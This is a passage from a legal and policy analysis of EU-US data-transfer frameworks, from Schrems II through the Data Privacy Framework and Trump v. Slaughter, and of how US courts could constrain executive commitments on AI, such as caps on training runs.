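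Much of what the letters described rested on Presidential Policy Directive 28, which President Obama had issued in January 2014. It extended some privacy protections to foreigners and required agencies to make their surveillance "as tailored as feasible". The Commission was reassured that the directive would remain in effect when the administration changed, but a president could revoke it at any time.

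### Schrems II and the limits of a presidential directive

The Irish regulator reopened Schrems's complaint after his first victory. Facebook explained that it sent much of the data under standard contractual clauses, a contract template approved by the Commission, and Schrems revised his complaint in December 2015 to cover those transfers. The regulator came to agree with his view of American law, and in May 2016 it went to the High Court to have the validity of the clauses tested.

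Privacy Shield did not exist when the regulator brought its case, and the case never challenged it. Facebook helped make it an issue by arguing that the Commission's new finding that Privacy Shield gave adequate protection also bound the regulator for transfers under standard contractual clauses. The High Court also asked whether the new ombudsperson gave Europeans a proper remedy. The US government joined the proceedings and took part in the hearing of evidence.

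The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Privacy Shield on 16 July 2020, in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (Schrems II). This time the Court assessed the American safeguards themselves, starting with proportionality. Under EU law, a measure that limits privacy must go no further than strictly necessary. Its legal basis must itself define how far the interference goes, with clear rules and minimum safeguards against abuse.

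One basis for American surveillance was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a statute that allows the government to target foreigners outside the United States for foreign intelligence. Under the PRISM programme, internet companies had to give the NSA all communications to and from a "selector", such as an email address. Under another programme, UPSTREAM, the operators of the internet's main cables and switches had to let the agency copy and filter traffic. A special US court approved the programmes each year but did not check whether agencies had chosen individual targets properly. The Court of Justice found that Section 702 set no limits on the power it conferred and gave foreigners no guarantees.

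The other basis was Executive Order 12333, under which the NSA could tap cables on the Atlantic seabed before data reached the United States. According to the Irish High Court, no statute governed this activity and no court oversaw it.

Obama's directive applied to surveillance under both Section 702 and Executive Order 12333, so it was the main hope of saving Privacy Shield. The Court found it inadequate for two reasons. The directive let agencies collect data in bulk when they could not use an identifier for a specific target, which left the scope of collection too unclear. It also gave individuals no rights they could enforce in court, as the US government conceded when the judges asked. Even perfect compliance by American agencies would not have changed the result, because a European who suspected a violation could not have sued over it.

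The ombudsperson was supposed to make up for the missing remedies. The Commission had acknowledged that Europeans had no legal recourse against some forms of surveillance, including surveillance under Executive Order 12333. But the Charter guarantees a remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal, and the ombudsperson was a State Department official who was appointed by and reported to the Secretary of State. The Commission's decision mentioned no protection against dismissal and gave the ombudsperson no power to issue binding orders to intelligence agencies. The US government had promised that the agencies would correct any violation, but the Court called this a "political commitment" and found no legal safeguards that individuals could rely on.

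### A right that neither government could waive

Both arrangements had survived elections. Safe Harbor began in President Clinton's last year in office and lasted through both of George W. Bush's terms and most of Obama's. The first Trump administration kept Privacy Shield. Officials on both sides still supported the arrangements, which failed only because judges tested a promise between two executives against a constitutional right. The Charter has the same legal rank as the EU's founding treaties, so the Commission could not give up part of it to make commerce easier. American officials could not waive it either, and they could offer only what the president already controlled.

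Schrems was also able to get two rulings without proving that any agency had read his messages, while the members of Congress in *Goldwater v. Carter* could not get one on the president's power to end a treaty. EU law lets people complain if their data has been or could be transferred, and they don't have to show that an interference with their privacy harmed them. The Irish High Court found that Europeans would have great difficulty showing standing, the right to bring a case, in an American court.

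A US statute alone would not have been enough. Section 702 is an act of Congress, and it did not meet the Court's standard any more than the executive order did. The Court did not require protection to take the form of legislation, since both a country's domestic law and its international commitments can count. However, the faults it found in the directive and the ombudsperson are hard for a president to fix alone. Presidents can instruct their own agencies, but ordinarily only Congress can let foreigners sue the government or create a court whose judges the president cannot remove.

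A stronger legal form on the European side would not have helped either. In 2017 the Court applied similar requirements to a draft treaty with Canada on airline passenger data and concluded that the EU could not enter into it as written. The judges relied on that opinion repeatedly in Schrems II.

The result can be criticized as a double standard. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so European intelligence agencies largely escape the rules that the Court of Justice applied to the NSA. The Irish High Court had asked whether it should compare American law with the member states' own laws, but the Court of Justice chose the GDPR and the Charter as the standard. It reasoned that a company's commercial transfer falls under EU law whatever a foreign agency later does with the data. In October 2020 it narrowed the gap by applying strict limits to member states that make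 telecoms companies retain or hand over data in bulk. Spying that European agencies do without ordering a company to help remains mostly outside its jurisdiction.

An AI agreement's risk of annulment depends on how it affects individuals. An incident hotline or a plan to compare methods for testing models would give a private person almost nothing to complain about. But if an agreement relied on an adequacy decision to send Europeans' chatbot conversations to the United States, any of those users could file a complaint.

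### What happened to the data

The Court declined to keep Privacy Shield in force temporarily while companies adjusted. It said that ending the framework immediately would not create a legal vacuum, because the GDPR permits some transfers without an adequacy decision, such as those a person explicitly consents to or that a contract requires. These exceptions suit occasional transfers, such as those for a hotel booking, better than the constant transfers of a social network.

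| Arrangement | Commission decision | Annulled | Lifetime | Gap before the next decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 26 July 2000 | 6 October 2015 | 15 years, 2 months | 9 months |
| Privacy Shield | 12 July 2016 | 16 July 2020 | 4 years | Almost 3 years |

Standard contractual clauses were the main fallback in both gaps. The European company sending the data and the company receiving it sign the Commission's template, which commits them to EU standards and gives the people concerned rights they can enforce. A contract between two companies cannot bind the NSA. Schrems II upheld the template all the same, because it contains ways to stop a transfer when the parties cannot keep their promises:

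1. Before sending anything, the companies must check whether the law of the destination allows the recipient to comply.
2. If the clauses are not enough, the sender must add safeguards. Strong encryption is one possibility.
3. If no safeguard is sufficient, the sender must suspend or end the transfer.
4. If the sender carries on, the national regulator must step in and stop it.

American surveillance law was the same whichever document companies signed, so a recipient subject to Section 702 had much the same problem under standard contractual clauses as under Privacy Shield. Before the ruling, the Commission had assessed American law once for everybody. Afterwards, thousands of companies had to assess it themselves, and regulators in different countries could disagree with them and with one another. The European Data Protection Board, which brings those regulators together, can settle disagreements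 between them with a binding decision.

After the July 2020 ruling, Privacy Shield membership no longer gave companies a legal basis in Europe for receiving new data. The Commerce Department continued to run the programme, however, and told members that the ruling had not released them from their obligations. Under the International Trade Administration's original terms, companies that left still had to apply the programme's principles to any data they had received as members, for as long as they kept it.

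Facebook's parent company, since renamed Meta, kept transferring data under the clauses after Schrems II. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion for doing so, the largest GDPR fine up to that time, and gave it five months to suspend further transfers. The regulator had not proposed a fine, but the European Data Protection Board required one. Meta never had to stop the transfers, because in July 2023, before the deadline, the Commission adopted its third adequacy decision for the United States, the Data Privacy Framework, ten years after Schrems first complained.

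## The Data Privacy Framework and its dependence on a presidential order

The Data Privacy Framework (DPF) kept the rules for companies much as they were under Privacy Shield. Its negotiators concentrated on the two faults the Court of Justice had found in 2020: American surveillance had no clear limits, and Europeans could not take a complaint about it to an independent tribunal. In October 2022, President Biden issued *Executive Order 14086* to address these faults, and the Attorney General added a regulation setting up a Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department. Congress passed no law on either point. The European Commission based its July 2023 decision on the order and the regulation, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*. The European Parliament had advised against the decision, but its advice was not binding.

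Christakis, Propp and Swire, who supported the executive route in 2022, argue in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that a statute would have had its own problems. Ordinary federal courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury, which many Europeans with a privacy complaint could not do. If Congress had created a special court, someone would almost certainly have sued over whether Congress could protect its judges from dismissal by the president. The presidential order and regulation avoided both problems, but the executive can withdraw them.

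Two older bodies, both created by Congress, completed the arrangement.

| Part of the DPF | Its job | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on surveillance | Restrict what US intelligence agencies collect and how they use it | Executive order |
| Data Protection Review Court | Decides complaints about surveillance | Executive order and Attorney General's regulation |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Monitors the agencies and reviews the complaint system | Statute |
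| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Acts against companies that break their privacy promises | Statute |

### Limits on what the agencies may collect

Under Biden's order, an agency may intercept communications only if doing so is necessary for an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it. "Necessary" and "proportionate" are terms of EU law, and Privacy Shield had failed on these points. But the order uses "necessary" more loosely than the Court of Justice does. An agency must consider less intrusive sources first, but it judges for itself whether interception is necessary, and interception can qualify even when it is not the only way to get the information.

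The order lists 12 legitimate objectives, including counterterrorism and the protection of elections. It forbids spying to suppress dissent or to give American companies a commercial advantage.

Agencies may still collect data in bulk, without a search term or other identifier that picks out a target, if targeted collection could not reasonably produce the information. They may use bulk data for only six purposes, such as countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. The president can add purposes and keep them secret if publishing them would endanger national security, so nobody outside the government can be sure that the published list is complete.

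### A complaint about surveillance

A teacher in Lyon who suspects that the National Security Agency has read messages she sent through an American email provider does not have to prove that it did.

1. She complains to the French data protection authority, which sends the complaint to Washington.
2. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the Director of National Intelligence, examines the classified records. If an agency has broken US law or the order itself, the officer chooses a remedy, such as deleting her data, and the agency must comply.
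3. The officer sends back a fixed reply, which is that the review either found no violation or led to a remedy. She does not learn which, or whether anyone ever intercepted her messages.
4. She can then apply to the Data Protection Review Court. An intelligence agency that disputes the officer's decision can apply too. Three judges with security clearances take the case and select a special advocate, also with a clearance, to argue for her interests.
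5. If the judges disagree with the officer, they substitute their own decision, and the agencies must obey it.
6. The teacher gets the same fixed reply from the court. The Commerce Department keeps a record of her complaint and asks at least every five years whether the agencies have declassified anything about it.

The court's power to give the agencies binding orders is an improvement over Privacy Shield, whose ombudsperson had no such power. The judges also have more protection, because the Attorney General must choose them from outside the government and may remove them only for causes such as misconduct, neglect of duty or incapacity. But that rule doesn't restrain the president. Schrems's privacy group noyb points out in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the president can change the order at any moment.

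The order also gives the United States a less visible way to withdraw. The Attorney General decides which countries' residents may use the complaint system, and can remove the EU from the list after finding that its inclusion no longer serves the national interest.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agency with five Senate-confirmed members, has the job of checking the system from outside. The Attorney General must consult it when appointing judges. Biden's order "encouraged" the board to review the handling of complaints every year and to certify publicly whether the system was following the order, but did not require it to do either.

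### A complaint about a company

Now suppose the teacher uses an American fitness app whose maker has joined the DPF. She discovers that the company sold her health data to advertisers after promising not to. Alex Greenstein, who directs the DPF at the Commerce Department, described the complaint process at a conference that Duball covered in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). The company has to answer her complaint. If its answer does not settle the matter, she can turn to an independent dispute-resolution body and then to binding arbitration, with the FTC as the last step.

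The FTC's authority comes from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. No American law required the app's maker to join the DPF. By joining, the company told the public that it would follow the DPF's privacy principles, and selling the data made that statement false. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

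The FTC would compare the company's published promises with what it did with the data. If they did not match, the likely result would be a consent order, a settlement that typically binds a company for 20 years. A first deception often brings no fine, but violating a consent order can be expensive. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of several deceptions, including falsely claiming to comply with Safe Harbor. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

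This is how a voluntary commitment becomes enforceable, and the same reasoning could apply to an AI company that breaks a published safety pledge. But the FTC chooses its own cases and the teacher cannot make it take hers, so it matters a good deal who controls the agency.

### The General Court's judgment in Latombe

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the Commission's decision in September 2023. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, the first time an EU court had upheld a data deal with the United States.

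Latombe's main target was the Data Protection Review Court, which he called a "para-judicial body under the executive power" (Nash, 2025, *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*). The Attorney General consults the oversight board before choosing judges, but Latombe objected that the board is also part of the executive. The General Court answered that the board's members must come from both parties and cannot hold other government posts. It also relied on safeguards for the judges. According to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*, these include a rule that the Attorney General and the intelligence agencies may not hinder or improperly influence the judges' work.

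Latombe's second objection was that the Data Protection Review Court, created by an executive order and a regulation, was not a tribunal "previously established by law", which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. The General Court held that the formal rank of the founding text did not matter if the text contained enough guarantees of independence. This is the most important holding in the case for commitments built on executive action, because it means that a president's instructions to his own officials can satisfy a constitutional requirement of the EU.

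Latombe complained that no judge or independent authority has to approve bulk collection in advance. The General Court read *Schrems II* as requiring only that judges can review the collection afterwards, which the Data Protection Review Court can do. Latombe's complaint had some support in *Big Brother Watch* (2021), where the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception needs independent authorisation from the outset, but the General Court did not think that the lack of it made American protection inadequate. Nash considers this a narrow reading of the earlier cases that the Court of Justice might not share.

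The General Court rejected two other arguments. It found no breach in the president's power to add secret purposes for bulk data. It also did not accept that US law needed a general ban on important decisions made about people entirely by computer. On that point, it found that the GDPR often still applies to transferred data and that American statutes cover the main areas of concern, such as credit, housing and jobs.

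The General Court judged the DPF by the law and facts of July 2023. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that the Court of Justice had previously taken later events into account. The General Court's approach was convenient for the Commission because, by September 2025, President Trump had fired members of both the oversight board and the FTC.

The General Court left such changes to the Commission, which must monitor US law continuously. If that law changes, the Commission can "suspend, amend or repeal" its decision, according to a court press release quoted by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The Commission is therefore responsible for deciding whether a deal it negotiated still works. Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official in charge of data flows, told the conference that Duball covered, "we will continue to defend the system that we have put in place".

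Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, and the case was still pending in November 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds, which concern the appointment and dismissal of the judges, the meaning of "established by law", bulk collection without prior approval, and the president's secret additions. He does not contest the July 2023 cut-off in any of them, so the appeal is a poor way to test anything that has happened in Washington since. The Court of Justice might avoid the substance by finding that Latombe had no right to sue, a question the General Court skipped.

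If Latombe wins on his argument that the tribunal was not "established by law", another executive order could not repair the DPF, because the fault would be that an executive order created the tribunal. Congress would have to create it by statute, and would then face the problem of protecting its judges that Christakis and colleagues describe.

### The oversight board without a quorum

In January 2025, President Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members. According to midpage's summary of *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), that left one Republican, too few for a quorum. Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The statute that created the board does not expressly limit the president's power to remove its members, so the courts had to decide whether Congress had limited that power by implication.

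Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the firings of two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board were illegal and void. He reasoned that unlimited power to fire members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended his ruling that summer while the government appealed. In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar dispute about the FTC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the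 board.

Nash thinks the board probably cannot open new investigations without a quorum. Its staff did, however, issue the *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* (2025) on 25 September 2025. The report covers the intelligence agencies' new rules under Biden's order and opens with a statement by the board member Beth Williams. This was the review Biden had encouraged, but it came as a staff report from a board with no Democrats. Three weeks earlier, the General Court had cited the board's two-party membership as a reason to trust the DPF.

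### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. A 1914 statute allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump cited none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same clause against President Roosevelt.

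In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held by six votes to three that Congress could not limit the president's reasons for firing a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. FTC commissioners exercise that power when they make binding rules, investigate companies and sue them. The majority left open whether Congress can protect Federal Reserve officials, or judges who sit outside the ordinary federal courts, from removal.

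On the same day, noyb called on the Commission to withdraw the DPF in an orderly way. EU treaty law requires an independent authority to supervise data protection. According to noyb, a country with "essentially equivalent" protection must have one too, and the Commission had relied on the FTC to fill that role. The group counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. The decision's statement that the president can remove commissioners only for the three reasons in the 1914 statute is more damaging, because it is no longer true.

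Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) gives noyb's argument firmer legal support. In a 2010 case against Germany, the Court of Justice held that data protection authorities must be independent of government even when they supervise only private companies. The GDPR also instructs the Commission to consider, among other factors, whether a foreign country has an independent regulator, and the article concludes that independence must be a condition of adequacy. The Commission has some room to disagree, because the GDPR does not say that a country without an independent regulator cannot be found adequate.

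Schrems went further the next day in noyb's letter to the Commission, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026). He argued that if Congress cannot create an independent executive body, a president cannot create one by internal order, so the Data Protection Review Court has lost its independence too.

Christakis and colleagues reply that *Slaughter* limits Congress, and that a president who restricts his own power to dismiss officials takes no power from the presidency. They rely on *United States v. Nixon*, the 1974 Watergate tapes case, in which the Supreme Court held that a Justice Department regulation bound the executive while it remained in force. They also note that *Slaughter* preserved earlier rulings allowing job protection for lower-ranking officers, among whom they count the review court's judges.

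Christakis and colleagues read *Slaughter* more convincingly than Schrems does. But Schrems also argued that independence granted by an executive order means little when any president can revoke the order, and their answer to this is weaker. As they point out, the Attorney General could repeal the regulation only through a public procedure with stated reasons, but Biden's order has no such protection.

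The oversight board's position is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the ruling probably applies to other commissions that wield executive power, such as the power to sue, issue binding rules or adjudicate claims. The board mainly investigates and advises, so Congress may still be able to protect its members from removal without cause.

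### The official response

On 31 July 2026, the chair of the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affected the DPF, but did not ask for a suspension (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). BBB National Programs argues in *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken* that a new assessment could put the DPF on a stronger footing. The organisation sells dispute-resolution services to DPF members, so it has an interest in that outcome. In a new assessment, the Commission would have to explain how the FTC can be independent when the president may fire its leaders at will, or why it does not need to be.

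By November the Commission had not published such an explanation. Greenstein said at the conference that he saw no practical impact, because FTC commissioners "remain fully able and obligated" to enforce the law against companies that break their DPF commitments. Klingvall said the matter was under "ongoing assessment" with US officials and stressed that the ruling mainly concerned companies, not surveillance.

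Greenstein is right that the FTC has kept its powers, but Talus is concerned about who controls them. A president who wanted the FTC to leave the fitness company alone could now fire a commissioner for pursuing the teacher's complaint. Neither Schrems nor Talus cited an example of such interference in their letters, but EU law does not require one. The Court of Justice looks for safeguards against political influence, and the United States has just lost the safeguard that the Commission cited.

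More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the DPF in November 2026, according to the Commerce Department. The Commission could suspend it, but that is unlikely in the current geopolitical climate, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026). The more serious threat is another lawsuit. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a challenge based partly on *Slaughter*, though he had not filed it by 19 November. If he starts with a national regulator or court, as he did twice before, the Court of Justice could consider everything that has changed since 2023.

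Christakis and colleagues argue that an annulment based only on the FTC would do limited damage. Companies could switch to standard contractual clauses, because the safeguards in Biden's order protect European data however a company transfers it. If a president revoked the order, companies that use the clauses would lose those safeguards too. Far more of the data trade therefore depends on the order than on the DPF.

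### A statute that failed and an order that survived

So far, the order has held up better than the statute. President Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders on his first day back in office but left this one in force. Nash thinks a president is unlikely to revoke it unless they want to end the DPF, because revoking it would make transatlantic business more expensive. The order has survived an election because it helps the American companies that receive the data.

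The FTC's protection failed even though Congress had enacted it, the Supreme Court had upheld it, and it had lasted for more than a century. The Court decided that Congress had no right to impose it on the president. A limit that presidents impose on themselves avoids this problem, and Christakis and colleagues now see unexpected resilience in the executive route. A Verfassungsblog post suggests that President Trump could restore the FTC's independence over European data with an executive order like Biden's, though it rates the chances as low.

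Neither a statute nor an executive promise is enough to assure a foreign government that a US commitment will last. Congress can still write a commitment into law and give an agency the power to enforce it, but after *Slaughter* it cannot stop the president from firing the heads of an agency like the FTC. The president can promise not to fire them, but can also withdraw that promise.

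## When United States courts can undo an executive commitment

*Trump v. Slaughter* freed the president from a limit set by Congress. In other cases, US judges have stopped presidents who acted without enough authority from Congress, and they could block an AI commitment built on executive action for the same reason. Before striking down a presidential act, a court asks whether the plaintiff has standing to sue and whether the Constitution or a statute gave the president the power to act.

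### Who can sue

To have standing in a federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, not just strong disapproval of a policy. The injury must have happened or be about to happen, the government's action must have caused it, and a ruling must be able to help. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, the surveillance law that later contributed to the end of Privacy Shield. They believed the government was probably intercepting their calls to clients and sources abroad but could not show it, so the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing.

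The requirement that a plaintiff show an injury also shields promises to talk or to share warnings from legal challenge. A critic who thinks the US-China incident channel gives too much away to Beijing cannot meet that requirement, and neither could a supporter if a president closed the channel, so courts are unlikely to decide whether it survives.

A promise to cap the computing power used in training, or to block the release of new models until a government has tested them, would restrict companies. The president could guarantee it only by ordering them to comply. A lab that had to stop a training run would have standing to sue, because the order would cost it money and a judge could lift the order.

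A president could also ask for restraint instead of ordering it. The executive branch once persuaded foreign steel producers to limit their exports to the United States, on the understanding that Washington would not impose import restrictions. A consumer group sued, but in *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974) an appeals court upheld the arrangement because the producers' undertakings did not claim to be enforceable, according to the Congressional Research Service. A dissenting judge objected that both sides still expected the undertakings to change the producers' behavior. Under this precedent, a training cap that US labs accepted voluntarily as part of a deal with China would probably survive in court, but any of the labs could abandon it.

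### Presidential authority and promises abroad

The leading case on presidential authority is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). Truman had seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the power to do so. Justice Jackson's framework from the case includes a middle category, a "zone of twilight" in which Congress has neither authorised the president's action nor forbidden it. Jackson wrote that the result in this zone is likely to depend on events more than on abstract legal theory.

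*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) shows how a president can win in that zone. Iran had released 52 American hostages under an agreement with the Carter administration. In return, the United States promised to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in US courts and send the claims to a tribunal in The Hague. Dames & Moore, an engineering company that said Iran owed it more than $3 million, sued so that its case against Iran could continue.

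The Supreme Court upheld the deal. It found that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign transactions in emergencies, authorised the president to transfer Iran's frozen assets. IEEPA did not authorise him to suspend the lawsuits, but the Court allowed the suspension because presidents had been settling claims against foreign governments since the country's early years and Congress had accepted the practice.

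President George W. Bush tried and failed to honour an international obligation. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken a treaty by not telling 51 Mexicans facing death sentences that they could contact their consulate, and it required American courts to review their cases. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused to reopen the case of one of the 51, José Medellín.

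In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled for Texas, holding that President Bush could not use a memorandum to turn an International Court of Justice ruling into domestic law. The ruling bound the United States internationally, but only Congress could make it domestic law because the treaties behind it were not self-executing. Bush's lawyers relied on *Dames & Moore*, which had upheld a president's settlement of foreign claims. The Court replied that presidents had settled such claims for generations but had never given state courts an order like this one. Texas executed Medellín that August, putting the United States in breach of its international obligations.

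A training cap agreed with China would resemble Bush's order more than Carter's deal. Presidents have no long practice of limiting private research to keep a bargain with another country, so Congress has had no such practice to accept.

### The ruling on emergency tariffs

IEEPA returned to the Supreme Court in 2026. In 2025, President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the law to impose tariffs, first on Canada, Mexico and China and then on almost every trading partner. The worldwide rate was at least 10%, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. The tariffs applied regardless of existing trade agreements. Seven small businesses and 12 states sued in two cases.

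On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and the government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. Its case therefore depended on a clause in IEEPA that lets the president "regulate" importation. Chief Justice Roberts answered that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The clause lists nine verbs, including "block" and "prohibit", and none of the other eight grants a power to raise revenue.

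The majority in the tariff case divided over the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly before the executive can claim a power of great economic or political importance. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied on the doctrine, while Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting for three justices, argued that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers tariffs and that the doctrine should not apply to statutes on foreign affairs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks weaker.

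A president who read a vague law broadly to cap AI training could not count on any of these groups. Roberts rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives that power to Congress alone, but he left open whether one might apply to other powers. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the decision may depend on which branch holds the power being used. That reading would weaken the legal case for a training cap, because the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce also belongs to Congress.

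Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but put those rulings on hold during the appeals, and the government collected more than $200 billion before the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down. The Court did not say whether importers should get refunds. An AI order with equally weak legal support might last for a year, long enough to affect a generation of models, or a judge might block it within weeks.

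### What happened to the tariff deals

Trump had used the tariffs as leverage, promising governments lower rates in return for promises of investment or market access. The plaintiffs challenged only the tariffs, so the Court did not rule on the deals, but its decision removed the threat that had produced many of them. Two days later, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the United States would stand by its deals and expected its partners to do the same, Fortune (2026) reported.

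Japan signalled that it would keep its promise to invest $550 billion in American projects in exchange for a 15% tariff, according to The Washington Times (2026). But a senior tax official in its governing party called the situation "a real mess". Most of the first $36 billion was for a gas power plant in Ohio, according to Oman Observer's *What happens to all these trade deals now?* South Korea, which had pledged $350 billion over ten years, also left its agreement in place while it watched developments.

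Indonesia stood by the agreement it had just signed but asked to keep the zero tariff it had won, according to ACMA's *Tariff Ruling May Impact Trade Deals as EU Delays Ratification*. Malaysia's trade minister noted that Washington had other legal tools.

The EU and India were more hesitant. The European Commission said "a deal is a deal", but *Tariffs*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, noted that the EU had paused ratification. The European Parliament's trade chief wanted the administration to clarify its policy first. India postponed talks on completing an interim deal. Neither they nor the other four had formally reopened terms by late February.

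Governments that regretted their promises had little need to back out publicly, because they could carry them out slowly. Deborah Elms, a trade specialist at the Hinrich Foundation, told Fortune (2026) that "none of these deals are actually in force", because each side still had to certify that they were.

Japan and South Korea had a stronger reason to stay in their deals. Wester and Snedden, writing for the Asia Society, point out that the two countries' most valuable concessions came under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which the ruling did not affect. Section 232 lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security, and it explicitly mentions duties. The deals lowered the Section 232 tariffs on Japanese and South Korean cars. Japan's car exports to the United States are worth $58 billion, and South Korea's are worth $52 billion.

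Trump turned almost at once to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 to replace the lost tariffs. That section allows an import surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days to address a balance-of-payments deficit, and no president had used it for tariffs before. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the fit is doubtful because a balance-of-payments deficit is not the same as a trade deficit. The government had drawn the same distinction in an earlier brief defending the IEEPA tariffs. Section 301 of the same act, which the United States had already used against China, also remained available.

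The deals outlived the ruling partly because the president had other statutes to bargain with. An AI agreement would also need other statutes behind it. If Washington promised China a cap on American training runs and a court struck the cap down, it is not obvious which other law a president could use.

### Laws that might support an AI limit

Congress has passed no general law allowing the president to cap training or block a model's release, so a president would have to adapt an existing law.

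Export controls have the firmest legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending advanced chips abroad. In January 2025 the department extended the licence requirement to the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind that rule. The act exempts decisions made under it from most court review, so a chipmaker challenging a control would generally have to argue that the government had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers.

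But export controls apply when technology leaves the country or passes to a foreign national inside it. A lab that trains a model in the United States and keeps the weights there has exported nothing. The government could make the lab's work harder by refusing licences for its foreign staff, but that would not cap the size of a training run.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to domestic companies. It lets the president require them to fill defence orders first, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It also lets the government collect information from industry, which was the basis for the reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 AI order. A lawyer might stretch the allocation power to argue that a president could divert chips from large training runs. But to control a civilian market this way, the president must find that the material is scarce and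 essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. The argument for a safety cap would be nearly the opposite, that labs have too much computing power.

The one recent threat to use the act against an AI company came in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might use it to make the company supply its Claude models without their restrictions on military use. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records the threat.

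After *Learning Resources*, IEEPA still lets a president block or prohibit transactions. A president could probably use it to stop American cloud companies from renting computing power to Chinese labs. But the law requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it applies only to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. To stop an American lab's training run, the government would have to find such an interest, perhaps through a foreign investor, and persuade a judge that it justified controlling the whole project.

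The president also cannot use IEEPA to restrict the exchange of information across borders. In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A lab could argue that a model's weights or its answers are information too. The argument might fail, since weights are also the working parts of a product, but it would give a judge a reason to pause the order.

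A president could keep many promises about chips, cloud services and model weights that cross the border, but existing law provides no comparable support for a promise about what American labs do at home.

### Anthropic's case against the Defense Department

The government can also pressure a company by refusing to buy from it. Its dispute with Anthropic tested how far that power goes. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

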